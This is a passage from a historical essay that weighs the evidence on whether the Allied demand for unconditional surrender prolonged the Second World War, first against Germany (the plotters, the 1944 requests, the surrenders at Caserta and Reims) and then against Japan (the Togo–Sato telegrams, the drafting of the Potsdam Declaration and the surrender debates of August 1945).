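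But the Allies had refused contact with German dissidents before Casablanca as well. In September 1941, Churchill told Eden in a message that Luckhurst quotes in full that he was "absolutely opposed to the slightest contact" with them, because it would disturb the Americans and endanger relations with Russia. Lochner was also rebuffed seven months before the press conference. The demand made an existing refusal explicit, and dropping it would not have led the Allies to talk to the dissidents.

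The plotters and the Allies also wanted very different peace terms. Carl Goerdeler, the former mayor of Leipzig whom the plotters had chosen as chancellor, still hoped in 1943 to keep Austria, the Sudetenland and Germany's eastern border of 1914. Fleming describes a meeting in Spain that August at which Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of the Abwehr, proposed peace on Germany's 1939 borders to the British and American intelligence chiefs. The story rests on the memory of one of Canaris's deputies. If it is true, Canaris was asking the Allies to leave Austria inside Germany three months before they publicly promised to make it independent.

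Moltke's circle was willing to concede much more to the Allies. At the end of 1943, his friends in Istanbul drew up a paper for the Americans that accepted unconditional surrender as justified and offered to let the western Allies in while the German army held a line against the Russians in Poland. These men did not object to the demand as worded. The obstacle was the separate peace in the west, which Washington could not have accepted however the demand was worded.

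Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, also asked what the phrase meant, and he had real power. The British learned through a Swedish businessman in December 1943 that Himmler would send an officer and a party official to find out. They proposed to answer that unconditional surrender needed no definition, according to an American telegram quoted in the forum thread *FDR's Tragic Refusal to Deal with the German Resistance*. Two months earlier Himmler had explained the extermination of the Jews to his SS generals, and it is difficult to imagine any Allied government settling with him.

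Stauffenberg placed his bomb on 20 July 1944 without any assurance from the Allies. His fellow conspirator Henning von Tresckow had told him the attempt must go ahead whatever the outcome. The blast killed four men, but Hitler survived, apparently because someone had moved the briefcase behind a heavy table leg, and the coup collapsed once people in Berlin knew he was alive. A friendlier Allied statement might have won over a few more generals before the attempt, but afterwards the regime killed or imprisoned most of the people who might have responded to one.

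### The requests of 1944

Officers planning the landing in France began to object to the demand early in 1944. General Barker, the head of personnel at Eisenhower's headquarters, SHAEF, called it a grave mistake to treat unconditional surrender as "our irreducible demand". In March the American Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Roosevelt to reassure the Germans publicly. They pointed out in their paper, available at History Commons, that the three Allied governments had talked a lot about punishing war criminals and much less about letting most Germans lead normal lives in a German state.

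Roosevelt refused on 1 April. He wrote that "German philosophy cannot be changed by decree, law, or military order" and that the change might take two generations. Marshall told a British colleague that they were "up against an obstinate Dutchman". Roosevelt also turned down a British proposal to exempt Germany's satellite states, although Hull warned him, in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, that the Soviet government supported it. He gave way on the satellites within weeks.

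Eisenhower and Smith, his chief of staff, tried next, putting their case on 13 April to Edward Stettinius, the under secretary of state, who was in London. In his telegram home, reproduced in the same *FDR's Tragic Refusal to Deal with the German Resistance* thread, Stettinius asked for a joint American, British and Soviet statement defining the phrase. Eisenhower and Smith hoped the statement would create a mood in which the army's resistance would collapse, as it had in Tunisia, and a "German Badoglio" might come forward to surrender. Smith wanted Eisenhower to follow the statement with a call to the German commander in the west once the Allies had broken through the German defences.

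Tunisia is an odd example to use as evidence that the demand prolonged the war. The Axis army there, about 250,000 men, surrendered in May 1943, less than four months after the demand was announced at Casablanca. It was trapped against the sea and could not escape. The surrender suggests that German troops would accept captivity despite the demand once their position was hopeless enough.

Secretary of State Hull replied in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)*, reminding London that the president "holds very strongly" to the principle, though he thought the generals' request deserved every consideration. He suggested finding out whether the European Advisory Commission, the three-power body drafting policy for Germany, could agree on a declaration. Nothing came of this before the landings.

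In May Roosevelt agreed to a declaration stressing that Germany's defeat was certain, but Churchill and his cabinet rejected it. This counts against Fleming's treatment of Roosevelt as the only real obstacle. Fleming finds Churchill's opposition incomprehensible unless he was doing Roosevelt a favour, but Churchill gave a good reason, which the Army's history at ibiblio reports. He argued that Germans would later accuse the Allies of bad faith if the declaration left out German war crimes, and that including the crimes would terrify Germans into fighting harder.

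In November, with the Allied advance stuck near the German border, Eisenhower asked again. He blamed German resistance on the army's iron discipline, the party's stranglehold, and propaganda convincing Germans that unconditional surrender meant the destruction of their country. This time Roosevelt himself proposed a statement, but Churchill objected that it would look like weakness during a stalemate. He added that the Germans feared Russian conquest, not Allied occupation, and that he would remain "set on unconditional surrender which is where you put me". Eisenhower agreed to wait for a clear success, but in December the Germans attacked in the Ardennes.

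The British historian Michael Balfour disagreed with the critics about what the Allies could honestly have said. He had worked on wartime propaganda to Germany and, as a friend of Moltke's, cared about the opposition. In *Another Look at "Unconditional Surrender"* (1970), he accepted that the phrase was useful to Goebbels but doubted that a truthful alternative would have been much less useful to him. By 1944 the Allies intended to occupy Germany, take land from it in the east, put its leaders on trial and disarm it permanently. Eisenhower had noticed that Moscow would probably want several million Germans as labourers after the war, and that saying so would help the propagandists. An attractive statement would have had to omit most of this, and Germans would have accused the Allies of trickery after the war, as they had accused Wilson after 1918.

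At Yalta on 11 February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin finally offered a public reassurance. They declared that they did not intend to destroy the German people, and that Germans could hope for a decent life once Nazism and militarism were gone. German soldiers continued to die at nearly the same rate in March and April. But Soviet armies had already reached the Oder when the Allies issued the declaration, so this is little evidence of what the same reassurance might have done before the Normandy landings.

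### Why the Germans fought on

Softer Allied wording would not have changed Hitler's mind, since he did not intend to surrender on any terms. On the day he invaded Poland, long before the Allies made their demand, he told the Reichstag that November 1918 would never be repeated. On 31 August 1944, with the army in France destroyed, he told his generals that the time for a political decision had not come and that they must fight on until the enemy coalition broke apart.

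Italy's king dismissed Mussolini, but nobody in Germany had the standing to dismiss Hitler. Ian Kershaw, in *The End* (2011), makes this central to his account of why the regime held together into 1945. He argues that most Germans had lost faith in Hitler by then, but the structures of his personal rule remained, and every minister, regional party boss and army commander still depended on him separately. After the bomb plot, Himmler, Goebbels, Martin Bormann of the party office and Albert Speer of the armaments ministry each gained power and used it to keep the war going. Kershaw does not think the demand for unconditional surrender was decisive. It gave commanders a ready justification for continuing, but they had other reasons to continue.

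Terror was one of these reasons. German military courts executed 48 German soldiers in the First World War and at least 15,000 in the Second. In the spring of 1945 Himmler ordered that all the men in any house showing a white flag be shot. Whatever the Americans promised, a mayor who tried to spare his town could be hanged hours before they arrived.

The Nazi leaders also knew they had committed crimes. In March 1943, after a talk with Hermann Göring, Goebbels wrote in his diary that they had gone so far on the Jewish question that they had no way out, and that this was good because people who have burned their bridges fight harder. He used the Casablanca demand for unconditional surrender in much the same way, as a reason to fight on. Softer terms could not have swayed the men around Hitler unless they included an amnesty for murder, which no Allied government proposed.

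John McCloy, the US assistant secretary of war, argued in early 1944 that fear of the Red Army, not unconditional surrender, kept the Germans fighting. Events a year later gave his argument some support. The Allies made the same demand on both fronts, so if it had been the main reason for resistance, German troops should have resisted about equally on both. In April 1945 more than 300,000 of them surrendered in the Ruhr, while the armies facing the Russians fought hard and then tried to escape to the west.

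Some German troops on the western front were still resisting, though. In *Letter from Eisenhower on the Possibility of a German Surrender*, Eisenhower (1945) told Roosevelt on 31 March that even the remnants of broken divisions kept fighting until Allied troops surrounded them.

Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz tried to explain this stubbornness in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948). Both had worked in wartime intelligence on German morale, and they used interrogations of prisoners, captured documents and regular polls of prisoners taken in the west. They found that a German soldier mostly fought as long as his squad or company held together, fed him and had officers he trusted. A hard core of Nazis, some 10 to 15 percent of the enlisted men and a larger share of the junior officers, kept the others in line. Most soldiers took little interest in the wider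 war. Of 140 prisoners captured on 23 and 24 December 1944, a week into the Ardennes offensive, only 35 percent had heard of it, and 7 percent thought it important.

Men who did not know about their own army's largest attack in the west were probably not following Allied declarations closely. Yet politics still played some part, since roughly three in five prisoners said that autumn that they trusted Hitler, and only about a third did so by March. A weakness of the sample is that it includes only men whom the Allies captured alive. Omer Bartov also argues in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that the small-group explanation fails in the east, where losses destroyed the groups too quickly and Nazi belief did more to hold the army together.

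For civilians the main source is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, whose interviewers questioned 3,711 people in the western zones of Germany in June and July 1945. Asked what had been hardest for civilians during the war, 91 percent said the bombing. Confidence in victory and in the leaders had fallen steadily, but people kept working as long as they had the means to, which the Survey attributed largely to the power of a police state. The interviews were about bombing rather than surrender terms, and were conducted for an occupying army a few weeks after the defeat, so they can't establish how many Germans the demand for unconditional surrender had frightened. But because civilians could despair of the war and still keep working, there was a limit to how much any reassurance from London or Washington could have achieved.

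### No separate deals: Caserta, Lüneburg and Reims

The allies shared the demand, so none of them could accept a German surrender that suited it alone. In practice they allowed local commanders to capitulate, which was looser than the procedure the London press had described the previous September. According to Papers Past's *Terms for Germany*, that procedure required a German commander to bring Eisenhower the General Staff's endorsement in person, with no preliminary talks.

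The demand for unconditional surrender was supposed to reassure Stalin, and events in Italy put it to a hard test. In March 1945 Karl Wolff, the senior SS general there, met Dulles in Switzerland to discuss surrendering the German forces in the country. The western Allies told Moscow about the talks but refused to let Soviet officers take part, saying this was a purely military matter on an Anglo-American front. Stalin did not believe them, and on 3 April he wrote to Roosevelt that the Germans had agreed to open the front in return for easier peace terms. Roosevelt replied with an unusually angry letter about the "vile misrepresentations" of Stalin's informers. This was the worst quarrel of the alliance, and it happened even though the Allies were insisting on unconditional surrender in the talks.

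On 20 April Washington and London ordered Dulles to break off contact, and he resumed it about a week later. Two German officers signed the surrender at Caserta, near Naples, on 29 April, with a Soviet general watching, and the ceasefire took effect on 2 May. The order therefore delayed the surrender by some days, but the German side caused more of the delay. Wolff had to win over the army commander, General Heinrich von Vietinghoff, who wanted military honours for his men. By 28 April Vietinghoff thought the fighting would end within a day or two in any case, because his troops had no ammunition left.

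By then the western Allies had prepared for the possibility that nobody in Germany would surrender. Eisenhower had warned at the end of March that the Allies might have to proclaim victory themselves. The U.S. State Department was discussing the text of a proclamation in April, on the assumption that Allied troops would hold nearly the whole country when it was issued.

Dönitz, Hitler's successor, wanted to surrender only to the British and Americans. He hoped to keep fighting in the east long enough to bring soldiers and refugees west. On 3 May his envoy, Admiral Hans-Georg von Friedeburg, offered Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery the surrender of the German armies that were retreating from the Russians. Montgomery refused because those armies were fighting his ally, but said he would take individual soldiers who came in with their hands up. The next day, on Lüneburg Heath, he accepted the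 surrender of the German forces in the Netherlands, Denmark and north-west Germany, which he could treat as a surrender on his own front.

Friedeburg then went to Reims and made the same offer to Eisenhower, who would accept only a surrender on every front at once. Jodl arrived on 6 May to argue for more time. Eisenhower threatened to close his lines to anyone coming from the east, and Dönitz authorised Jodl to sign, which he did in the early hours of 7 May. The ceasefire took effect shortly before midnight on the 8th, so Dönitz gained nearly two more days for people to flee west.

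Without the rule against separate deals, the western war would probably have ended sooner, perhaps by three or four days. The fighting in the east would have continued, with German troops free to move there and Stalin able to say that his suspicions in April had been correct. American and British planners had foreseen something like this in late 1943. Their estimate, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers*, was that Germany would seek a negotiated peace and keep trying to divide its main enemies. Luckhurst cites the historian Alan Wilt's view that the demand lessened the Allies' suspicions of one another to some extent but did not end them. Given the correspondence over Italy, even that may be generous, but no ally made a separate peace.

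### How strong is the evidence?

Good evidence from the time supports the claim that the demand helped Nazi propaganda, and both governments' staffs believed it. But nobody measured how much longer Germans fought because of the demand. Neither the prisoner polls nor the Bombing Survey separates its effect from the effects of fear of the Russians or the police, and by the autumn of 1944 Goebbels could also use the Morgenthau plan in his propaganda.

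The evidence that the demand blocked a coup is much weaker. It comes largely from officers speaking after the war or quoted at second hand, and their behaviour in July 1944 often contradicts these accounts. If the demand did block a coup, it most plausibly did so in early 1943, just after Stalingrad, when a few wavering commanders might have listened to a better offer. But Witzleben, the most senior of the officers Fleming quotes, had held no command since the spring of 1942.

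The delay from refusing separate deals is the easiest to date, and it amounted to days in April and May 1945. It is harder to estimate how much time the refusal saved, because Hitler's whole plan after August 1944 was to wait for the Allies to fall out, and a private negotiation with any German would have encouraged him to keep waiting.

This evidence supports a delay of days or perhaps weeks more easily than one of months. Eisenhower's request of April 1944 was still reasonable. The few paragraphs he asked for might have persuaded some German units to surrender in France that summer, though the Allies would first have had to agree on what to put in them.

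## Did the demand prolong the war against Japan?

Critics of the demand argue that Japan would have surrendered before the atomic bombs fell and the Soviet Union attacked if the United States had promised in May, June or July 1945 that the emperor could keep his throne. This charge is more definite than the one they can make about Germany. The Germans who wanted to stop fighting in 1944 had no control over the army, but a year later Japan still had a working government, its foreign minister was looking for a way to end the war, and American codebreakers were reading his telegrams. Whether the critics are right depends on who in Tokyo could have accepted such a promise and what else those men wanted.

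### Six men who had to agree

The six-member Supreme War Council made Japan's decisions about the war, and it had to be unanimous. Its members were Prime Minister Suzuki Kantaro, Foreign Minister Togo Shigenori, Army Minister Anami Korechika, Navy Minister Yonai Mitsumasa and the two chiefs of staff, General Umezu Yoshijiro and Admiral Toyoda Soemu. Emperor Hirohito normally approved what the council had settled and did not choose between its members' positions. The cabinet also had to be unanimous, and an army minister could bring it down by resigning, so Anami could block a surrender by himself.

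The council planned to inflict such heavy losses on an invasion that the Americans would negotiate. Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* describes how the staffs correctly predicted a landing on Kyushu, the southernmost main island. By August they had fourteen divisions there, and about 10,700 aircraft, many meant for suicide attacks. They believed that American morale was brittle and that one terrible battle would win Japan a peace well short of unconditional surrender. An imperial conference approved the plan in June, although the staff papers it received forecast a food shortage that threatened much of the population.

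Anami and Umezu were betting that the Allies would stop insisting on unconditional surrender once enough Americans had died. This was less foolish than it sounds. American planners had expected six Japanese divisions on Kyushu on the day of the landing. On 29 July, after decoded messages had revealed far more, the intelligence chief of General Douglas MacArthur, who was to command the invasion, warned that the attackers might not outnumber the defenders. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the naval commander in the Pacific, had privately withdrawn his support for any invasion in May. Truman approved only the first of the two planned landings, and casualties were his main worry. Nobody can show that Anami and Umezu were wrong, because the battle never took place.

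The council also hoped for help from the Soviet Union, which had a neutrality pact with Japan. In mid-May the council's six members agreed to ask Stalin to mediate, but they could not agree on what to offer the Allies. Anami refused to discuss terms that treated Japan as defeated, since its armies still occupied so much enemy territory. Stalin had already promised at Yalta to join the war against Japan within three months of Germany's defeat, so he had no interest in ending it first.

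Several Japanese officials in Europe also contacted Americans about peace that spring and summer. The CIA's *Memoranda President Japanese Feelers* treats these contacts as local initiatives with at most tacit approval from Tokyo. The government had authorised only the approach to Moscow.

### The telegrams between Togo and Sato

On 12 July Togo instructed Sato Naotake, the ambassador in Moscow, to tell the Soviet government that the emperor wanted the war to end quickly, but that Japan would have to fight on as long as Britain and the United States insisted on unconditional surrender. Hirohito wanted to send Prince Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister, to Moscow as his envoy. Konoe would have had no terms to bring, because the six had never agreed on any.

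Sato, a former foreign minister, told Togo bluntly that the plan would fail. He dismissed the promises he was supposed to pass on as "pretty little phrases devoid of all connection with reality", the words that gave Frank's 2020 National WWII Museum article, *Pretty Little Phrases*, its title. The best Japan could hope for, he wrote, was unconditional surrender or something close to it.

Togo (1945) answered on 17 July that asking for mediation did not mean accepting unconditional surrender, and that Japan could still deal the enemy a severe blow. The next day Sato (1945) explained that his advice had not covered the throne. He wrote that if the form of government were safe, it hardly mattered what the rest was called, which was "a matter of degree".

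On 20 July Sato put his whole case in a long telegram. He wrote that Japan had lost control of the air and sea, and that the enemy might burn the rice harvest in the fields. He asked whether sacrificing seventy million citizens would make the emperor safe. He proposed accepting most of the enemy's conditions and reserving only the "national polity" (*kokutai*), the political order centred on the imperial house. Japan might keep this question out of the peace treaty by calling it a domestic matter, and perhaps hold a constitutional convention for appearances. He admitted that writing such things to his own government was a great crime.

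Togo replied on 21 July that he had fully understood Sato's telegram of the 18th, but that Japan could not accept unconditional surrender "in any situation". He still wanted a conditional peace through Soviet help, but said he could not yet name the conditions "on account of internal and external relations". He did not say whether a guarantee for the throne would change his answer.

American intelligence officers decoded this traffic and circulated it to senior officials in a daily summary called "Magic". Historians have argued over the exchange ever since the United States released it. Frank argues that Sato had suggested almost exactly what critics think Washington should have offered, and that Togo had turned it down. He writes that any American who read the two telegrams could only conclude that a pledge to keep the imperial system would not bring surrender.

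Gar Alperovitz draws the opposite conclusion in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1995). According to Burr's summary in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), Alperovitz argues that Truman and his advisers learned from the mid-July intercepts that the emperor was ready to give in if the Allies showed more flexibility. Truman wrote in his diary on 18 July of a telegram from the emperor "asking for peace".

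Togo's telegram of 25 July is the best evidence for Alperovitz's view. An American naval officer, Captain Ellis Zacharias, had suggested in a broadcast that Japan could surrender and still benefit from the Atlantic Charter. Togo wrote that Japan had no objection to a peace based on the Charter. He said the difficulty was the enemy's insistence on the "formality" of unconditional surrender, and if that continued, Japan would have to hold out until it collapsed "because of this one point alone".

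Sato saw the weakness in this at once and asked on 28 July whether Tokyo had therefore accepted demilitarisation and Korean independence, and if so, why it had not told the Soviets when it first proposed an envoy. Togo could not say that Tokyo had accepted these terms. He wrote on 2 August that it would find it hard to settle concrete terms all at once, although it was inclined to study the Potsdam Declaration as a basis for them.

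Frank is right that the telegrams contain no sign that preserving the throne would have been enough on its own. But they prove less than he claims, because Togo was replying to an ambassador's opinion, not an Allied offer. He was speaking for a council that included Anami, and he could not commit it in a telegram. Togo's reason for refusing to name terms also weakens the critics' case. If the six council members could not agree on what would satisfy them, their government still could not have replied to an American promise about one of their wishes.

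Not every American drew Frank's conclusion. Three days after Togo's refusal, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was still urging Truman to reassure the Japanese about their dynasty, though he may not have seen the refusal. The State Department's *Peace feelers through the Soviet Union* could not establish exactly which Japanese messages reached the American delegation at Potsdam, although Truman said in 1956 that he had known of both approaches before Stalin mentioned them. Joseph Grew, who had been ambassador in Tokyo for ten years and wanted more than anyone else in Washington to promise the Japanese that they could keep their throne, thought the Konoe mission was a ploy to exploit American war-weariness, according to the National WWII Museum.

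### A sentence about the throne

Grew was acting secretary of state for much of that summer. On 28 May he told Truman that the greatest obstacle to surrender was the Japanese belief that it would mean the end of the emperor and the throne. He proposed stating that the Japanese, once thoroughly defeated, could decide their own political future. Truman said he had been thinking along the same lines and sent him to consult Stimson and the military chiefs. They liked the idea but thought the moment was wrong while the fighting on Okinawa was unfinished and the bomb was untested. Few of those present could mention the bomb. On the same day John McCloy suggested to Stimson, his chief, dropping the phrase "unconditional surrender" because it meant loss of face.

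In a telegram of 15 June, Secretary of State Edward Stettinius (1945) similarly suggested that the Allies might issue a joint demand at or after the coming summit, with some assurances about Japan's future. Grew wanted to issue a statement sooner, when Okinawa fell. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Grew, 1945) records that Truman turned him down on 18 June and put the matter off until the summit. Grew replied that it was "all guesswork" whether a statement would work, but that they could lose nothing by making one.

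Later that day Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, warned the president that insisting on unconditional surrender would make the Japanese desperate and increase American casualties. Alexander quotes the warning in *The Emperor Preserves His Realm* and reports that Truman answered that he did not feel he could do anything to change public opinion. In a Gallup poll that month, a third of Americans wanted Hirohito executed, and very few wanted to leave him alone.

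Stimson took up the idea next. On 2 July, in *Proposed Program for Japan*, he told Truman that an invasion would probably mean a more bitter fight to the finish than in Germany. He thought a warning might get the Allies "the equivalent of an unconditional surrender" without an invasion. He wanted the warning issued before any landing, and thought it would be more likely to work if the Allies added that they did not exclude a constitutional monarchy under the present dynasty. His attached draft included such a sentence. The clause on Japan's future government went through four versions in 24 days.

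| Version | Japan's future government |
|---|---|
| Stimson's draft, 2 July | May be a constitutional monarchy under the present dynasty, if the world is completely satisfied that it will never again aspire to aggression |
| Revised draft, early July | The same, if the "peace-loving nations" are convinced that it genuinely intends to follow peaceful policies |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, 18 July | Whatever form the Japanese people choose, subject to guarantees against aggression |
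| Potsdam Declaration, 26 July | A peaceful and responsible government that the Japanese people have freely chosen |

Stimson, Grew and the secretary of the navy approved the early July text, which survives as the State Department's *Draft Proclamation by the Heads of State* (1945). But when the State Department staff committee discussed the plan on 7 July, two of Grew's colleagues, the assistant secretaries Archibald MacLeish and Dean Acheson, attacked it. MacLeish thought that if Washington was replacing unconditional surrender with stated terms, it should tell the American people so plainly. Acheson asked why the Japanese military were so anxious to keep the emperor if he was as harmless as Grew believed.

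Cordell Hull, the former secretary of state, sent his objections to James Byrnes, who had just taken over the State Department. Hull feared that militarists in Tokyo would defeat the offer, and that its failure would encourage the Japanese and cause an uproar in the United States. He suggested waiting for the full effect of the bombing and for Soviet entry. Byrnes agreed that the statement should come later and omit the commitment on the throne. According to Burr, he was already inclined that way.

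The military chiefs objected to the sentence about the monarchy for different reasons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for the President* (1945) warned that the emperor's devotees might take "the present dynasty" to mean that the Allies would depose or execute Hirohito and enthrone a relative, and that Japanese radicals might take it as a promise to preserve emperor worship. The chiefs advised cutting the sentence partly because they wanted to be able to use Hirohito's authority to make his armies abroad lay down their arms.

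In the deleted sentence, the Allies would have said only that Japan might be allowed a monarchy later, if they were satisfied with it. Those who call this a promise to keep the emperor overstate it. No one reading it in Tokyo could have learned whether Hirohito himself would remain emperor or be put on trial.

Stimson accepted the chiefs' version. He also got Truman to replace "until her unconditional capitulation" with a milder phrase, because the only dictionary he had with him defined a capitulation as a conditional surrender (Stimson, 1945, *Proposed Proclamation to Japan*). But he had second thoughts about the throne, and on 24 July he told Truman that an assurance about it might decide whether the Japanese accepted. By then the text had gone to China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, for approval, so Stimson asked Truman to be ready to reassure the Japanese privately through diplomats if they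 hesitated over that one point. Truman said he had it in mind and would take care of it, but he gave no such reassurance before the bombs fell.

The Americans also delayed the warning. In mid-July, *The Conduct of the War with Japan* (Stimson, 1945) urged sending it promptly, but Byrnes told Stimson the next day that he and Truman had another timetable. Truman was waiting to learn when the atomic bombs would be ready. When he got the dates on 24 July, he told Stimson that they gave him his cue. The order to bomb went out on 25 July, and the declaration was published a day later.

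### The declaration and Suzuki's answer

Under the terms in the State Department's *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments* (1945), Japan would lose its empire but keep its four main islands and some minor ones. Its soldiers could go home once they had disarmed. The Allies would put war criminals on trial, occupy points in Japan until it was peaceful and disarmed, and then leave. The Japanese could keep the industries they needed to live on. As the first section described, only the armed forces had to surrender unconditionally. The terms did not mention the emperor. State Department staff thought this implied that he might stay, though the department's policy was to hold him in protective custody.

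Togo saw that the Potsdam Declaration offered terms, and that they were milder than he had feared. He also noticed that Stalin had not signed it. Stimson's draft had left a bracketed space for Stalin. On 28 July Togo told Sato that Japan would decide how to respond after the Soviets replied about Konoe. Sato had little patience with this, and on 30 July he wrote that Stalin must have known of the declaration beforehand.

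The cabinet had agreed to publish the declaration without comment, and the censors cut the passages promising that soldiers could go home and that the Allies would not enslave the Japanese. The military wanted a public rejection. At a press conference on 28 July, Suzuki called the declaration a rehash of the Allies' 1943 Cairo statement and said there was nothing to do but "ignore it entirely" and fight on. This wording comes from the American radio monitors' translation, printed as *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki* (1945).

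Suzuki used the verb *mokusatsu*, literally "to kill with silence," and said in the same answer that Japan would fight on to win the war. Some writers have argued that he meant only to withhold comment and that a bad translation led to Hiroshima, but his statement about fighting on is hard to read as a request for time. Bix (2005) reports in *Japan's Surrender Decision and the Monarchy* that Yonai told his secretary that day that there was no need to rush. A few days later, some ministers argued that Japan should have accepted the terms, as did business leaders on a cabinet advisory committee. Suzuki ignored them because neither the emperor nor the army agreed.

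### One condition or four

An American bomber destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Early on 9 August Tokyo learned that the Soviet Union had declared war and invaded Manchuria, and the six met that morning. All six now accepted that Japan should end the war on some terms, and all insisted on preserving the throne. Togo wanted to accept the Potsdam Declaration with that one condition, and Suzuki and Yonai supported him. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda wanted three more conditions: Japan would disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals, and not be occupied.

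News of the bomb on Nagasaki arrived during the meeting and did not break the tie. Suzuki told Kido Koichi, the emperor's closest adviser, that the council had settled on four conditions, and Kido at first agreed to them. Frank suggests that Kido and the emperor may still have sided with the hard-liners or, more probably, feared that the armed forces would disobey an order to surrender with fewer conditions. That afternoon Konoe, together with the emperor's brother and a former foreign minister, persuaded Kido that the Allies would treat four conditions as a refusal. The emperor then came to the same view.

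Anami told the cabinet that afternoon that the Americans had a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next. A captured American fighter pilot had invented the number under interrogation. Anami still argued for fighting on. After midnight, Suzuki asked the emperor to choose, and Hirohito decided to surrender on one condition. Over the next four days, Tokyo and Washington exchanged notes about what that condition meant.

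The split is the most useful evidence of what a promise could have done. Every member of the council wanted to preserve the throne, but a guarantee that it would survive would have satisfied only half of them. The other half also wanted the army to be able to tell its successors that it had never been beaten, a claim the Allies had come to regret leaving open to Germany in 1918. According to Burr, an Allied intelligence estimate had already concluded in early July that the Japanese army would need to believe that surrender would not discredit the warrior tradition and would let the military rise again.

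The timing also suggests that the Allies did not reject a deal. Until 9 August the six had not agreed on even the four conditions, so Washington had no Japanese offer of any kind to refuse.

### The bombs, the Soviet attack and the fear of revolt

The best-known dispute about the end of the war is over what finally persuaded the emperor to surrender. It matters here because the fewer shocks Japan's leaders needed, the more a promise might have done to end the war sooner. Asada Sadao argued in a 1998 article that the Hiroshima bomb was decisive. He cites Kido's recollection that Hirohito said on 7 August that Japan must bow to the inevitable, and Togo's account of an audience the next day in which the emperor told him to end the war as soon as possible. Frank broadly agrees, though he doubts that the emperor was as firm as Asada suggests.

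Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, reviews the same evidence and finds that nobody changed course after Hiroshima. The cabinet met on 7 August and decided to protest through the Red Cross. Straight after the meeting, Togo telegraphed Sato to press the Soviets for an answer. The Supreme War Council did not meet until 9 August, partly because some military members had other engagements. According to Suzuki's biography, he was finally convinced only when he heard of the Soviet invasion. Hasegawa also distrusts Kido, who spent the postwar years building up the emperor's reputation as a peacemaker.

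He concludes that Soviet entry alone might have led Japan to surrender before the American landing planned for 1 November, but that the atomic bombs alone would not have.

Frank instead attributes the delay after Hiroshima to doubts about how many bombs the Americans had. Japanese officers knew from their country's own small atomic programme how hard it was to produce the material for a bomb, so such doubts were reasonable until Nagasaki. He adds that Tokyo badly underestimated the Soviet attack. Commanders in Manchuria reported three infantry divisions where there were fifteen, and missed the main thrust from the west. This weakens the case that the attack came as a military shock on 9 August. It weakens the case for a diplomatic shock less, since the declaration of war ended all hope of Soviet mediation regardless of the size of the attack.

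The two events undermined different parts of the Japanese plan. Soviet entry ended the diplomatic approach to Moscow, while the bombs meant the Americans might never need to land on Kyushu, and without a landing Japan would have no great battle to bargain with. Hunger and fear of revolution also pushed Japan's leaders towards surrender. On 12 August Yonai told an aide that the bombs and the Soviet attack were "in a sense, gifts from the gods", because they let Japan stop without admitting to trouble at home. Bix gives more weight to the Soviets than to the bombs, and thinks Hirohito acted above all to stay on the throne and keep its real power.

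An official American history, *The Uncertain Summer of 1945*, attributes the end of the war to a rapid series of blows rather than to any single weapon. The evidence probably doesn't support a more specific conclusion. Most of the record of what the six men said in those days comes from memoirs and interrogations, and their officials burned many of the papers.

### Would an early promise have worked?

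Robert Butow's *Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1954) was the first full account from Japanese sources. Butow thought the war might have ended around the beginning of August if, in July, Stalin had received Konoe and the Allies had privately given Konoe the Potsdam terms and a week to win over his government. His suggestion concerns how the Allies delivered their terms more than the terms themselves. It also depends on help from Stalin, who was moving his armies east to attack Japan.

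Alperovitz thinks American officials knew of a way to end the war without the bomb, by softening the demand and letting the Soviet Union declare war. Hasegawa believes the war might have ended sooner if Truman had promised a constitutional monarchy and asked Stalin to sign the declaration. Both arguments therefore rely on a Soviet move as well as softer terms. Bix, who is as critical of Truman as either of them, says that Japan would "probably not" have surrendered if Washington had clarified the emperor's status.

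More recent books tend to agree with Frank. Marc Gallicchio's *Unconditional* (2020) finds that the argument in Washington was largely ideological. Conservatives such as Grew, Stimson and former president Herbert Hoover trusted Japan's old elite and wanted a quick peace that would limit Soviet gains in Asia. Supporters of Roosevelt's New Deal thought that elite, including the throne, had caused the war. Gallicchio concludes that Truman kept the demand because he wanted to root out Japanese militarism, and that the intercepts gave him little reason to expect surrender in return for a promise. Evan Thomas's *Road to Surrender* (2023) follows Stimson and Togo through the same weeks and stresses how close the hard-liners came to fighting on even after two bombs. Both books rely mostly on cables and diaries that historians have had since the 1990s, so the shift is one of interpretation.

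The date of the promise makes a large difference. In late May or June it would have reached a council that had just committed itself to the battle for Kyushu. Hirohito had told Konoe in February that peace would be difficult without one more victory, and he did not press its members to seek peace until late June. The council would quite likely have read an American concession made during the worst of the fighting on Okinawa as proof that its strategy was working. General George Lincoln, the army's chief strategic planner, warned in June that wording which invited negotiation might prolong the war.

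An earlier surrender is more plausible in late July. A clear guarantee of the throne in the Potsdam Declaration would have given Togo a far better argument for accepting it, and Stalin's signature would have ended Japan's wait for Soviet mediation two weeks early. Stalin had brought his own draft to Potsdam, so he was evidently willing to sign something. The six members of the Supreme War Council might then have held their 9 August debate at the end of July. But that would have been before Hiroshima and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, and Anami's side barely gave way even after both.

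The guarantee would also have had to be generous. According to Bix, the service chiefs took *kokutai* to mean the emperor's supreme command of the armed forces, which kept those forces under the chiefs' own control, while others at the last conferences took it to mean a monarch with political power. The Japanese offer of 10 August reserved the emperor's prerogatives as a sovereign ruler, which went well beyond Stimson's constitutional monarchy.

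A promise to keep the emperor would have helped most after 9 August, once Japan's leaders had decided to surrender and only his position was in dispute. Its absence probably delayed the surrender by up to four days. A delay of two weeks is possible, if one accepts Hasegawa's argument for combining the promise with Stalin's signature on the Potsdam Declaration. There is no good evidence for a delay of months, because in May and June no majority in the Supreme War Council would have surrendered on that promise alone.

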